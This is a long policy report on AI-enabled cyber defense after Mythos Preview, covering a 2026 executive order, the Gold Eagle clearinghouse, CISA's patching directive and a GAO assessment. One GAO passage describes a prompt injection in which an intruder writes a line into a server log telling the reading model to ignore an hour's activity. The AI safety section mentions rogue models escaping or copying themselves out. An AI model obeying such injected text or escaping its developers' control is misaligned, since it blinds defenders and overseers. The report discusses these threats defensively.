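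The research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on June 11. Some skeptics had argued that Anthropic was exaggerating, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) acknowledges. The review's authors, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), reached different verdicts on two skills:

- Writing exploits, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. The jump was real and large. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and well past GPT-5.5.
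- Discovering flaws in real software. The gain was unclear. Glasswing partners reported many more flaws than before, but they also spent much more on looking for them.

Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month scanning its code with an older model and finds five flaws. It then spends $20,000 with a new model and finds 60. The new model may be better, or the old one might also have found 60 with that much money. Only a test with equal budgets could distinguish between the two explanations.

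Epoch's doubts are about finding flaws, which matters more to defenders than writing exploits. But writing an exploit also helps a defender confirm that a flaw is real, as in AISI's test of its own cloud.

Anthropic has since made access more routine. On October 6 it opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Security professionals who qualify get the company's strongest models with fewer of the filters that normally block hacking requests. A utility's security team can therefore apply to Anthropic without waiting for a government program.

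### The order's provisions

*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) noted that the final text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22. The White House had therefore settled most of the provisions within about six weeks of the Mythos announcement. The table lists these provisions, the deadlines that the Congressional Research Service calculated, and the kind of AI each provision names.

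| Section | Task | Lead | Due | AI named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a)–(b) | Give priority to defending military and other national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Pentagon | July 2 | None |
| 2(c) | Issue directives and guidance on defending civilian agencies, on AI tools and on access to them | CISA | July 2 | "AI-enabled defensive tools" and covered frontier models |
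| 2(d) | Form a vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury | July 2 | Not specified |
| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | White House budget office | July 2 | "Advanced AI" |
| 2(f) | Hire more cybersecurity specialists | Federal personnel office | August 1 | None |
| 3(a) | Create classified tests and set a threshold for covered models | NSA | August 1 | AI models with advanced cyber skills |
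| 3(b) | Design a voluntary scheme for early government access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Covered frontier models |
| 4 | Give priority to prosecuting crimes that use AI | Attorney General | None | Any AI |

Section 2(c) of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the order's strongest wording on defensive AI. It requires CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators get "cybersecurity tools and services including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". Its examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

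Under the 2026 order, CISA must establish or expand programs that enhance "AI-enabled defensive tools". The order introduces the strongest general models with the word "including", which makes them one kind of defensive tool among others. The tools could also include purpose-built systems, such as a simple detector of unusual network traffic. In January 2025 Biden ordered a similar Pentagon program for "advanced AI models", which Trump later removed, but that program was not for small hospitals.

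However, the order doesn't give a hospital the right to a model, because CISA can only advise or help private operators. The words "where appropriate" also let officials decide that a particular operator shouldn't have a model that could be dangerous if misused.

Access alone may be of little use to a rural hospital with two IT staff. The hospital buys most of its software without the source code, so it can't scan that code as Glasswing partners scanned theirs. It could give a model its network settings and ask how an intruder might get from a reception computer to the patient records. AISI did something similar on its own platform, but it had engineers who could judge the findings and change the settings.

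The order covers "services" as well as tools, and services might suit such a hospital better. CISA's analysts could run the model, check the results and send the hospital a short list of changes. But this would take a lot of analysts if thousands of hospitals and utilities asked for help.

The order provides no money for either approach. The Congressional Research Service found that agencies have to use existing budgets and that Treasury made no specific request for clearinghouse funds for 2027. The grant review in Section 2(e) is for applicants "developing" ways to detect flaws with AI, so it might help a company that builds a scanner, but not a water utility that wants to buy one or pay someone to install updates.

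### The threshold, the 30 days and the bar on licensing

A model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its cyber capabilities pass a threshold based on classified tests. The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order does not state the threshold or require the NSA to publish it, although officials may share test results with developers and researchers.

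The same test is used to identify a model as both dangerous and potentially useful for defense. This makes sense for defenders who want to find long chains of weaknesses before an intruder does. The test is less useful for choosing a tool to scan ordinary code, since many models did about equally well at that in Britain's trial. A rural hospital might do better with a cheaper model below the threshold.

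Under Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered and can give the government access up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners". For example, if a company planned to let a group of banks and utilities use a model from September 1, it could give the government access from August 2. The 30-day limit is not a waiting period before public release, which might come months later or not at all.

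The government and the developer would also choose the trusted partners together, whereas in the similar Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose the first defenders. Selecting partners may be the most important part of the scheme for infrastructure, because a power company that was selected could repair its systems before criminals had access to the same model.

All of this is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, permit or approval for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer refuses to join, if the threshold covers too few models, or if 30 days is too short. Developers that do join may face probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

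The bar on licensing does not remove the government's powers under other laws, as officials showed later in June when they blocked access to Anthropic's newest models. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such compulsion affects companies' willingness to cooperate. A developer might hesitate to show the government an unreleased model after seeing it block access to models already on the market. The order also does not require a rule-based fallback, so a hospital that came to depend on a model could suddenly lose it and have no backup.

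The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, asked who would be responsible for the testing. CISA, Treasury and the NSA share the job of setting it up. The institute described CISA as "in tatters", so more of the work would probably fall to the NSA, whose main experience is with military and intelligence systems.

### One flaw's path through Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days after the deadline for forming it. Treasury runs it with CISA and the Pentagon. The White House (2026) described it as "a new operational model for cyber defense" that would use frontier AI to stay ahead of adversaries.

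The program concentrates on open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Suppose a free code library has a flaw that lets an outsider take control of any device using it. One such device is a gateway that sends pump readings from a water utility to its head office. The flaw would pass through five steps:

1. **Scan.** A bank that also uses the library checks its code with a frontier model and finds the flaw. AI companies and other users of their models do the scanning, according to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The clearinghouse tries to spread them across different software, so that ten companies don't pay to scan the same library.
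2. **Validation.** The bank sends in a report. Gold Eagle's software checks it and merges it with any duplicates. If the report meets CISA's disclosure rules, it opens a case in VINCE, an existing platform through which researchers privately tell software makers about flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE with the government.
3. **Ranking.** Automated tools and AI sort the reports for the institute's vulnerability team, CERT/CC. Government and industry engineers help to decide what comes first. A flaw in a library used by thousands of utilities should rank above one in a rarely used photo viewer.
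4. **Patch.** The library's volunteers write and test a repair, perhaps with help from the clearinghouse's engineers. The company that makes the gateway then adds the repaired library to its own product and issues an update.
5. **Installation.** The water utility tries the update on a spare gateway and installs it during planned maintenance. Until then its pumps are still exposed, even if officials have recorded the library as fixed.

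At the July launch, a senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle was already taking in and validating flaws. But the government was still building a secure way to send the information to the people who needed it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House also announced that work had begun on ranking flaws and coordinating scans, but published no totals.

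A month later, CISA described Gold Eagle more narrowly. Its August 14 fact sheet presented Gold Eagle as software for taking in reports, validating them and removing duplicates (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). VINCE remained the main tool for disclosing flaws. By early September, Gold Eagle was using VINCE for its own disclosures, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein for companies that might take part.

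There is much less evidence that the later steps were working. Mayer Brown noted that the launch announcement did not say whether software makers had promised to write patches or operators to install them. Officials did not name the participating companies, though Anthropic had said it would take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The clearinghouse has been ordered and is partly running, but nobody has published a test of whether it gets flaws fixed sooner.

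Accounts also differed on who could use the clearinghouse. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that anyone could submit flaws through VINCE. In August, McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* described the clearinghouse as unavailable to the public. Both can be true, because CISA told people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE and presented Gold Eagle as an extra channel for large numbers of AI findings.

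### Whether the clearinghouse does the right job

A month after the launch, security experts told Cybersecurity Dive that they doubted Gold Eagle would help much with scanning. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that coordinating scans "only works on the people inside the tent", because researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like and reporting what they find directly to maintainers. She thought the government could more realistically stop its own agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

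Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thought concerns about validation were "probably a bit outdated", because organizations had become much better at using models to separate real flaws from false ones. Moussouris still saw value in checking reports and removing duplicates before they reach maintainers. Her point applies especially to small projects, where volunteers may have to read 20 correct reports of the same flaw.

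The experts were more hopeful about ranking vulnerabilities and sharing information about them. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting, so it can tell developers what to fix first. It can also tell a utility that can't install the patch what to do instead, such as blocking outside connections to the gateway until the next maintenance shutdown.

Collecting information about so many unrepaired flaws in one place creates a new risk, because an intruder who broke into VINCE could learn of weaknesses in many companies' products at once, instead of attacking each company separately. The secure distribution system matters too, because each additional recipient could leak the information. But sending a warning to only a few recipients leaves everyone else unprepared.

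Treasury's leading role also drew criticism. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which gives the department useful contacts, but researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC and CISA for much longer. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, said the government should instead restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships. He also thought the private sector was already doing the job well.

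Industry had set up several similar programs. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others, helps open-source projects handle flaws. Chainguard started Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat started Lightwell. Someone who finds a flaw may now have to work out which program to tell first. Gold Eagle has the advantage of access to government intelligence, but this helps only if officials share enough of it.

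Companies also want legal protection before they share information about their own weaknesses. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits over sharing threat information, and a White House official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. It was due to expire at the end of September. According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), the expiry date had moved to December by mid-November, which still gave companies little certainty.

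Even with the law in force, a company may fear the consequences of reporting a flaw that has no patch. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, said there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that come forward. He wanted Congress to add stronger protections. Robert Costello, a former CISA technology chief, was more positive, especially about how shared findings could help local governments that can't look for flaws themselves.

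### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Open-source developers say AI-written bug reports have overwhelmed them, and some of those reports are strikingly accurate, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Even an accurate report takes a volunteer's time, because somebody has to write and test the fix. Companies face a similar problem, and Wiley Rein warned that they may find more flaws than they have the resources to fix.

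Anthropic's best-known figure is the 10,000 serious flaws its partners had found by June, but it doesn't show how many were fixed. The partners were scanning their own code, so they could at least start fixing flaws without waiting for an outside maintainer.

The company has also acted on the repair problem by supporting Akrites and promising to join the clearinghouse. US officials argued that defenders don't need to fix everything at once. At the Black Hat security conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", according to Wiley Rein. If most of the reported flaws are hard to exploit or sit in little-used software, it may be sensible to fix them later, but somebody first has to work out which flaws are dangerous.

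A hypothetical software library shows how far a clearinghouse could help. Its two volunteer maintainers can repair 10 flaws a month but receive 40 reports a month, so after six months 180 reports are waiting. If Gold Eagle removed half the reports as duplicates or mistakes, the backlog after six months would be 60, though still growing. Good ranking would ensure that the 10 monthly repairs fix the most dangerous flaws. Only more people, or AI-written patches that maintainers can trust, would let them repair more than 10 a month.

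CERT/CC may have the same problem. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that it lacked the funding for the analysts a program of this size needs, so reports could wait weeks or months. AI can sort the queue faster, but someone still has to contact the software maker, agree on a disclosure date and answer questions about the fix.

On the website of her company, Luta Security, Moussouris compared a disclosure program without the internal capacity to act on reports to "an organism without a digestive system". She also pointed out that flaws "don't resolve just because someone has identified them". The order's main weakness is that it has detailed provisions for finding and sharing flaws but no money for the people who repair them.

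Delays in fixing vulnerabilities were growing before most defenders had Mythos-class models. Organizations fully fixed 38% of the vulnerabilities in Verizon's annual study in 2024 and a smaller share in 2025, according to Tenable, which sells vulnerability management tools. Attackers have also sped up. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the security firm Mandiant reported in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after working attacks. In those cases, even installing patches immediately would have been too late, and operators would have needed a temporary protection such as disconnecting the affected device.

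Moussouris wanted officials to record a baseline so that outsiders could later tell whether Gold Eagle had helped. The most useful measure would be the time from a vulnerability report to the installation of a fix on most affected systems, measured separately for hospitals, utilities and other operators. The number of reports processed would be of little use because, like the count of AI uses that CISA had planned earlier, it would not measure protection.

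### CISA's directive on what to patch first

CISA carried out one part of the order quickly. On June 10 it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells civilian federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws fast and lets them leave minor ones for later. CISA (2026) based the ranking on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
- Does CISA know that attackers are already using the flaw?
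- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- How much control does a successful attack give?

An agency has three days to fix a flaw when all four answers point to the highest risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). This would apply if criminals were using an automated attack to take full control of the servers behind a public benefits website. An unexploited flaw in an internal printer can wait. In some cases the agency must also check for intruders who got in before the repair, since a patch does not remove them.

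The deadlines directly address the bottleneck in fixing flaws, whether a person or an AI found them. But a deadline helps only if a patch exists and the agency has staff to install it.

Agencies had 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that approves cloud services, set the same date for cloud companies to adopt matching rules. The directive therefore affects some private firms through their government contracts, but CISA can only recommend that water utilities follow it.

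CISA cites AI in its announcement as a reason for urgency, because attackers may use it to exploit a flaw soon after a patch comes out. The listed actions do not require agencies to use AI themselves. The directive therefore carries out the order's instruction to speed up the defense of civilian systems, but not its instructions on defensive AI tools and access to frontier models.

### CISA's access to models and its reduced role

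To help others use frontier models, CISA needs access to the models and staff who can use them. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA did not get Mythos when other federal agencies first did, and that it never replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025. An industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game" during the early response to Mythos.

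The order appeared to give CISA a chance to regain a role in AI cyber defense. Andersen told a conference in June that the agency would offer its federal partners access to some AI platforms before the end of that week, Cybersecurity Dive reported. His published remarks did not name the platforms. About the same time, officials were considering whether CISA should use Mythos to scan other agencies' networks (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). Such scans would resemble the work in CISA's 2024 pilot but use a much stronger model.

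Arranging access would be easier than finding staff. After CISA's earlier job losses, the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by as much as $707 million for 2027. But Axios reported that Andersen told employees CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for its most important work. New specialists could help, but they would need time to learn the systems and rebuild the trust that departing staff had with operators.

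Some experts had questioned CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts, so restoring its old size would not by itself solve the problem. But the order gives the agency more to do. CISA must write directives, help run the clearinghouse, take part in classified model testing and arrange access for small operators. Andersen was confident about these duties, noting that CISA's name was "all over that executive order".

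States may fill some of the gap. According to Wiley Rein, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program on August 10 to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure. The program could give Californian utilities an alternative to CISA, but utilities in poorer states might still depend on the agency.

On October 26, CISA published a strategy called "CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail". In it, the agency promises to deepen partnerships and anticipate new threats to government networks and infrastructure over the next four years (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). Both aims fit the executive order, but they depend on the staff and industry contacts that CISA has been losing.

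The White House had meanwhile created another body for some of the same problems. On October 4, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), published the next day, described CISA as "nowhere to be seen".

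CISA was still missing from public discussions of the task force a month later. Experts warned that the group might struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency, according to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. CISA may have been advising the group privately, but operators would still have had reason to wonder whom to call about an AI-related attack.

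By mid-November the task force was discussing how to get critical sectors to report attacks that use AI, Constantin reported. A power company that noticed an AI agent inside its network could help others by describing how the agent got in. To do so, it would need a trusted contact in the government and legal protection for sharing the details.

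## The US audit office's November 2026 assessment

The June 2026 executive order pushed agencies to spread AI-enabled defenses quickly. On November 20, GAO published a technology assessment (GAO-27-108458) of how defenders use AI and the obstacles they face. GAO found that generative AI has made defenders more capable, but that they have no widely accepted way to measure the AI's capabilities. Several of the assessment's policy options would limit what AI may do without human approval.

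### What defenders use and what holds them back

GAO's staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a several-day meeting of experts. They did not test any tools. The assessment is therefore a useful record of informed opinion on AI defenses, but it adds no trial results to those from DARPA and Britain.

GAO notes that defenders have used various kinds of AI for decades, including to analyze network traffic. Generative AI can now look for vulnerabilities in source code and quickly read through large amounts of network information. It can also make scanning more "dynamic" by accounting for newly discovered flaws and recent network activity. For example, an ordinary scanner might check a hospital's servers against a fixed list every Sunday. A scanner with generative AI might detect on Tuesday that a new flaw affects a server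 that began accepting outside connections on Monday.

These examples are about finding flaws and detecting intruders. None involves repairing software or keeping a physical service running.

GAO also describes two recent attacks that used AI. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. A second check might have stopped the attacker without any defensive AI. In June, an attacker had AI agents test malicious code against different security products to learn how to avoid detection. Attackers can do the same with any detector they can buy, whether purpose-built or general.

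Most of the difficulties that experts described to GAO concern generative AI. There are no widely accepted criteria for judging its abilities in attack or defense. Suppose one supplier tells a hospital that its tool found 80% of the flaws planted in a test program, and another says its tool saves analysts three hours a week. The hospital can't tell from these figures which tool would protect it better. The results of government trials are also hard to compare, because CISA and DARPA measured different things.

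Even better criteria would not produce a single score for whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and describes 44 ways AI might change the balance. It concludes that AI will improve some parts of defense and make others harder.

The experts also named poor data, privacy, cost, a shortage of AI skills, and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems as obstacles. Several complained of fragmented regulation and too little data sharing. Representatives of infrastructure companies in three sectors had already told GAO that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder, according to *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026).

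Generative AI also gives attackers something new to manipulate. An intruder might add a line to a server's log instructing the model that reads it to ignore the next hour's activity. In a separate briefing, GAO wrote that attackers and researchers keep finding new methods of this kind. It lists countermeasures from NIST, including filtering the instructions that reach a model and using a second generative model to detect attacks. The second model could have similar weaknesses, so it should not be the only check.

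### Deterministic and nondeterministic AI

GAO defines deterministic AI as models "designed to operate under strict rules with predictable outputs". Nondeterministic AI, such as generative AI, involves probabilities, randomness or choice, so the same input may produce different outputs. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, and the software running it usually picks at random among the likely ones. If an analyst asks twice whether a login looks suspicious, the model may answer "yes" the first time and "probably not" the second.

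The distinction between deterministic and nondeterministic systems only roughly matches the one between purpose-built and general systems. GAO's definition of deterministic combines two properties, and a system can have one without the other. They are repeatability, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and predictability, meaning that people can tell in advance what the system will do.

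Suppose a hospital trains an anomaly detector on six months of network traffic. The detector gives each server a score between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm above 0.9. One night the server that holds blood test results starts sending backups to a new supplier, and the detector scores it 0.93. Engineers who replay the same traffic 100 times get 0.93 every time. But nobody wrote a rule about backups, and the engineers could hardly have foreseen the alarm, because the score depends on thousands of numbers learned from data. After retraining, the same traffic might score 0.85 and raise no alarm.

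Such a detector is purpose-built and repeatable, but its errors are hard to predict. ATARC's *Cyber–AI Convergence* (2026), a white paper from a nonprofit that brings together government and industry technologists, similarly warns that narrow training sets and limited explainability can cause new kinds of failure.

| System | Same input, same output? | Can staff foresee its errors? |
|---|---|---|
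| Hand-written blocking rule | Yes | Mostly |
| Trained anomaly detector (purpose-built) | Yes, until retraining | Often not |
| Language model (general) | Often not | Often not |
| Language model that can choose only from approved actions (hybrid) | Often not | Partly, since the worst action is known |

Repeatability still makes a system easier to test, because engineers can reproduce a detector's mistake, correct it and confirm that the correction works. One successful test of a language model proves much less. If the model makes the wrong decision in 2% of runs on the same case, a single test has a 98% chance of missing the problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, engineers would need to run that one case 149 times, because 0.98 to the power of 149 is just under 0.05.

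Randomness is not always dangerous, however. Defenders often need a reliable check on the output more than they need the output to be consistent. The fuzzers in DARPA's contest, for example, altered inputs at random, but a crash proved that they had found a bug.

### Five options that affect the choice of system

GAO groups its 16 options under four goals: research (three options), the workforce (two), closing gaps in guidance and practice (four), and governing AI tools throughout their use (seven). Five of the seven governance options directly concern which AI system a defender should choose and how much freedom to give it.

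GAO is not recommending any of these options, although some begin with words such as "require" and "restrict". Policy options "do not endorse a particular course of action", according to GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), and they are for policymakers in general, including legislators, agencies and industry. GAO follows up on its recommendations, and is still tracking whether DHS carries out an earlier one on AI risks in infrastructure, but no agency has to explain why it ignored a policy option.

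GAO's tables attach "opportunities and considerations" to each option. Trials and official guidance from elsewhere also provide arguments for and against them.

**A deterministic fallback for critical functions.** GAO defines a fallback as an alternative that an organization prepares in advance, such as a rule-based tool or a manual procedure, for when an AI system is unavailable, fails or behaves in unintended ways. The option's title is "deterministic AI fallback", although a manual procedure isn't AI. The June block on foreign use of two Anthropic models is one reason to have a fallback, and the allied guidance on industrial systems already recommends one.

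A fallback costs money, though, and is usually the weaker system. An attacker might crash the AI to make a hospital rely on simple rules. Manual procedures also work only if staff still know how to follow them, so GAO's separate option on sustaining current security skills matters more.

**Validation before and during deployment.** Wrong patches that passed automatic tests were common in DARPA's contest, which is a good reason to check an AI tool's output before relying on it. Checking during use also matters because developers update their models. But validation takes skilled staff, and without accepted criteria each buyer has to invent its own tests. A large bank could easily handle the 149 runs in the earlier example, but they would be a lot of work for a rural clinic.

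CISA's pilot showed why a buyer might want proof that an AI product adds value, since some products improved very little on the tools its analysts already had. But such results go out of date quickly. An agency that rejected AI because of the products available in 2023 would have missed much better models two years later. An average can also understate the value of a tool that adds little in most months but catches one serious attack.

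One option would restrict autonomous, nondeterministic AI in "consequential functions" until it is certified. This could prevent a hospital from giving a language model control of its network before anyone had shown that the model was reliable. But certification needs a standard, and experts told GAO that no widely accepted one exists even for measuring what generative AI can do. The restriction could therefore last for years. Certifiers would also have to decide whether a model needs a new certificate after every update.

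The wording could also leave a gap. If the restriction applies only to AI that is both autonomous and nondeterministic, it would not cover a trained, deterministic detector that automatically blocks computers. Such a detector could still lock doctors out of a server, and it would repeat the mistake whenever it received the same input.

A rule requiring human authorization for consequential actions would cover both the detector and the language model, because whether it applies depends on what the AI is about to do. Its main drawback is that waiting for approval would delay those actions.

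### A hospital server at 2 a.m.

A hospital's AI system might detect the blood-test server sending large amounts of data to an unfamiliar address at 2 a.m. and propose cutting the server off from the network. An intruder may be stealing patient records, or the supplier may have started a new backup.

If the AI acts alone, it can cut off the server within seconds. That stops an intruder, but if the alarm is false, the wards lose access to test results for an hour. If the hospital requires approval, the AI has to wake the technician on call, who logs in, checks the address and decides at 2:20. A good technician would recognize the backup and leave the server running. But an intruder copying 1 gigabyte (GB) a minute would take another 20 GB of records by then and might reach other computers.

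The figures here are all invented to show what the choice depends on. Suppose one alarm in ten is a real attack, the 20-minute delay adds $200,000 of damage in a real attack, and a mistaken cutoff costs $20,000 in disruption. The third arrangement in the table lets the AI block only the server's outside connections, so the wards can still see results while the technician decides whether to block the rest.

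| Arrangement | Cost if the attack is real | Cost if the alarm is false | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cuts off the server at once | $0 | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Technician decides after 20 minutes | $200,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| AI blocks outside connections, and the technician decides about the rest | $100,000 | $500 | $10,450 |

The average in the second row, for example, is 0.1 × $200,000 = $20,000. With these numbers, full automation and human approval cost about the same, and the limited automatic action costs less than either. The limited action stops the copying but leaves the intruder 20 minutes to spread inside the hospital, so a real attack still costs $100,000.

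Small changes in the hospital's circumstances can reverse the first two results. If half the alarms were real, acting at once would cost $10,000 per alarm and waiting would cost $100,000. But if someone at a night desk answered in five minutes, and the damage fell in proportion, approval would cost only $5,000 per alarm. For a server that controls medicines in intensive care, a mistaken cutoff could be so harmful that waiting would be better even if most alarms were real.

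The calculation also assumes that the technician always decides correctly. If a tired technician approved half of the false alarms without checking, the average cost of the approval rule would rise from $20,000 to $29,000, because the hospital would suffer many of the mistakes as well as the delay.

Now suppose the AI provider has an outage that night. The hospital's fallback is a fixed rule that blocks outside connections if the server sends more than 5 GB in ten minutes to an address that isn't on an approved list. The intruder would lose the connection after about five minutes. Without a fallback, the hospital might notice nothing until morning.

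A more patient intruder could send 0.4 GB every ten minutes and take 14.4 GB between midnight and 6 a.m. without triggering the rule. The rule would also block the new backup, but staff could foresee that by reading the rule and add the supplier's address to the list beforehand.

### How much speed defenders need

Faster attacks strengthen the argument for letting AI act alone. GAO reports that attackers have begun using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also expect AI to favor attackers in the near term by reducing the time, skill and effort an attack takes. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), they say AI may let defenders act faster too.

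ATARC reports that AI has often shortened the time it takes to detect and respond to attacks, especially familiar ones. But participants in its discussions said AI works best when the problem is clearly defined, the data is good, and people keep the authority to decide. The hospital case fits this, because an AI allowed only to block an outside address has a much narrower job than one allowed to disconnect any server.

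The two sides disagree less if people can authorize a type of action in advance. For example, a hospital manager could approve all temporary blocks on outside addresses but require a call to the technician before the AI disconnects a server. Australia's advice to automate only narrow, reversible actions works this way, and Britain's Cyber Shield would also let system owners set limits for their agents. GAO's option would "require" authorization, but its title leaves unclear whether approval in advance would count and which actions are "consequential".

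A single national definition might suit some sectors badly, since disconnecting a server at night may delay payments at a bank but treatment at a hospital. The R Street Institute instead proposes voluntary guidelines for each sector on how people and AI agents should work together. These could reflect such differences, but a hospital short of night staff could ignore them.

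## How the lists written by AI safety researchers differ

AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent advanced AI from causing disasters, have also listed ways AI could protect people. Like governments, they want AI to find software flaws. They also want it to check whether countries keep their agreements and to help people reason better, uses that hardly appear in the official documents. Three lists from 2025 cover most of the range of their proposals, and a British state program has tried out a design from the same community.

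### Forethought's nine applications

The research organization Forethought chose its items by how much they could reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) has nine applications in three groups:

- Understanding what is coming: AI forecasting, AI that checks facts, and AI that helps with philosophy.
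- Reaching agreements: automated negotiation, tools that verify or enforce treaties, and monitoring that catches dangerous activity without exposing private information.
- Dealing with particular dangers: automated research on AI safety, much better information security, and monitoring for viruses that could cause a pandemic.

This test is strict. Forethought notes that AI could reduce existential risk indirectly, by raising crop yields and so perhaps preventing a war, but it guesses that the best applications will be more direct. An AI tool that stops criminals from shutting down one hospital probably wouldn't qualify. Information security qualifies because it could stop thieves from stealing powerful AI models and stop a "rogue" model from copying itself out of its developer's computers.

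Forethought also looks for tools that extra effort could finish sooner. A few months might matter if a protective tool then arrives before the threat. Suppose that in June criminals will have AI that can break into most hospital networks, but a tool that automatically installs security fixes won't be ready until September. Hospitals would be exposed for three months. If funders could get the tool finished by May, hospitals could be protected before criminals had the AI.

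Forethought expects to build most of these tools by adding specialized data, performance tests and scaffolding (the harness around a model) to general models, which would make most of them hybrid systems. The next general model may make the scaffolding obsolete, but Forethought thinks it can still be worth building for a critical period. It also warns that some items could do harm. For example, a small group might use better coordination tools to take power.

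### Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety"

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a list in the same month with a narrower purpose. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, covers strategies that rely heavily on future AI to help with the alignment problem, which is how to keep very capable AI systems from pursuing harmful aims of their own. He assumes "frontier AI labor", meaning the most capable models of the time doing work that people do now. He sorts the uses by what they would improve:

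- Safety: AI would do alignment research. It would also protect the wider world from rogue AI systems through cybersecurity, monitoring, tools that detect manipulation, and defenses against biological weapons.
- Knowledge of the risks: AI would help design tests for other AI systems and forecast what they will be able to do.
- Restraint: AI would help developers and countries negotiate limits and check that others keep to them, so that they can slow down when necessary.

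Carlsmith wants better cybersecurity mainly so that a rogue AI can't escape or take over other people's computers. He is most hopeful about formal verification, which means proving that software is correct. He thinks AI could radically improve security everywhere if it did enough of this work.

His list also has a tension that official ones such as CISA's lack, because strong cyber defenses could get in the way of some of its goals. Under restraint, he includes "offensive cyber techniques for shutting down dangerous projects", which work only if those projects have weak defenses. He also notes that some ideas for deterring reckless AI development depend on rivals being able to sabotage one another.

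Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI can help enormously but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He would like developers to slow down during this period and use the time for safety work, though he isn't sure it will exist or last long. A commenter objected that his categories describe today's debate about AI better than future AI, and Carlsmith agreed this was a risk. The essay has no budgets, deadlines or named agencies, so an official could not easily turn it into an order.

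### The Institute for Progress's proposals

*The Launch Sequence*, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is much closer to a government plan. It is a collection of project proposals by outside experts, including the AI safety figures Miles Brundage, Sella Nevo and David Dalrymple ("davidad"), according to *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security*, a post announcing the collection. The institute includes a project if America needs it to prepare for advanced AI and the market won't build it fast enough.

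The institute criticizes safety researchers for paying too little attention to defenses that would still work after dangerous AI has spread widely. Three of its seven security proposals deal with cyber defense or protecting AI systems.

The Institute for Progress's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) would spend $2.4 billion over three years. About $1.4 billion would pay for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software, and $1 billion for AI tools that help infrastructure operators. AI companies would also provide at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap AI for five years.

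The second part addresses installation, which most official plans neglect. Hospitals take an average of 491 days to install critical updates on their equipment, according to the proposal, partly because some updates break other software. If a database update stopped a power company's program for scheduling repair crews, an AI assistant would suggest changes to the program and document them, and the company's administrator could then install the update and the changes. The proposal mentions intrusion detection and response only as further possibilities.

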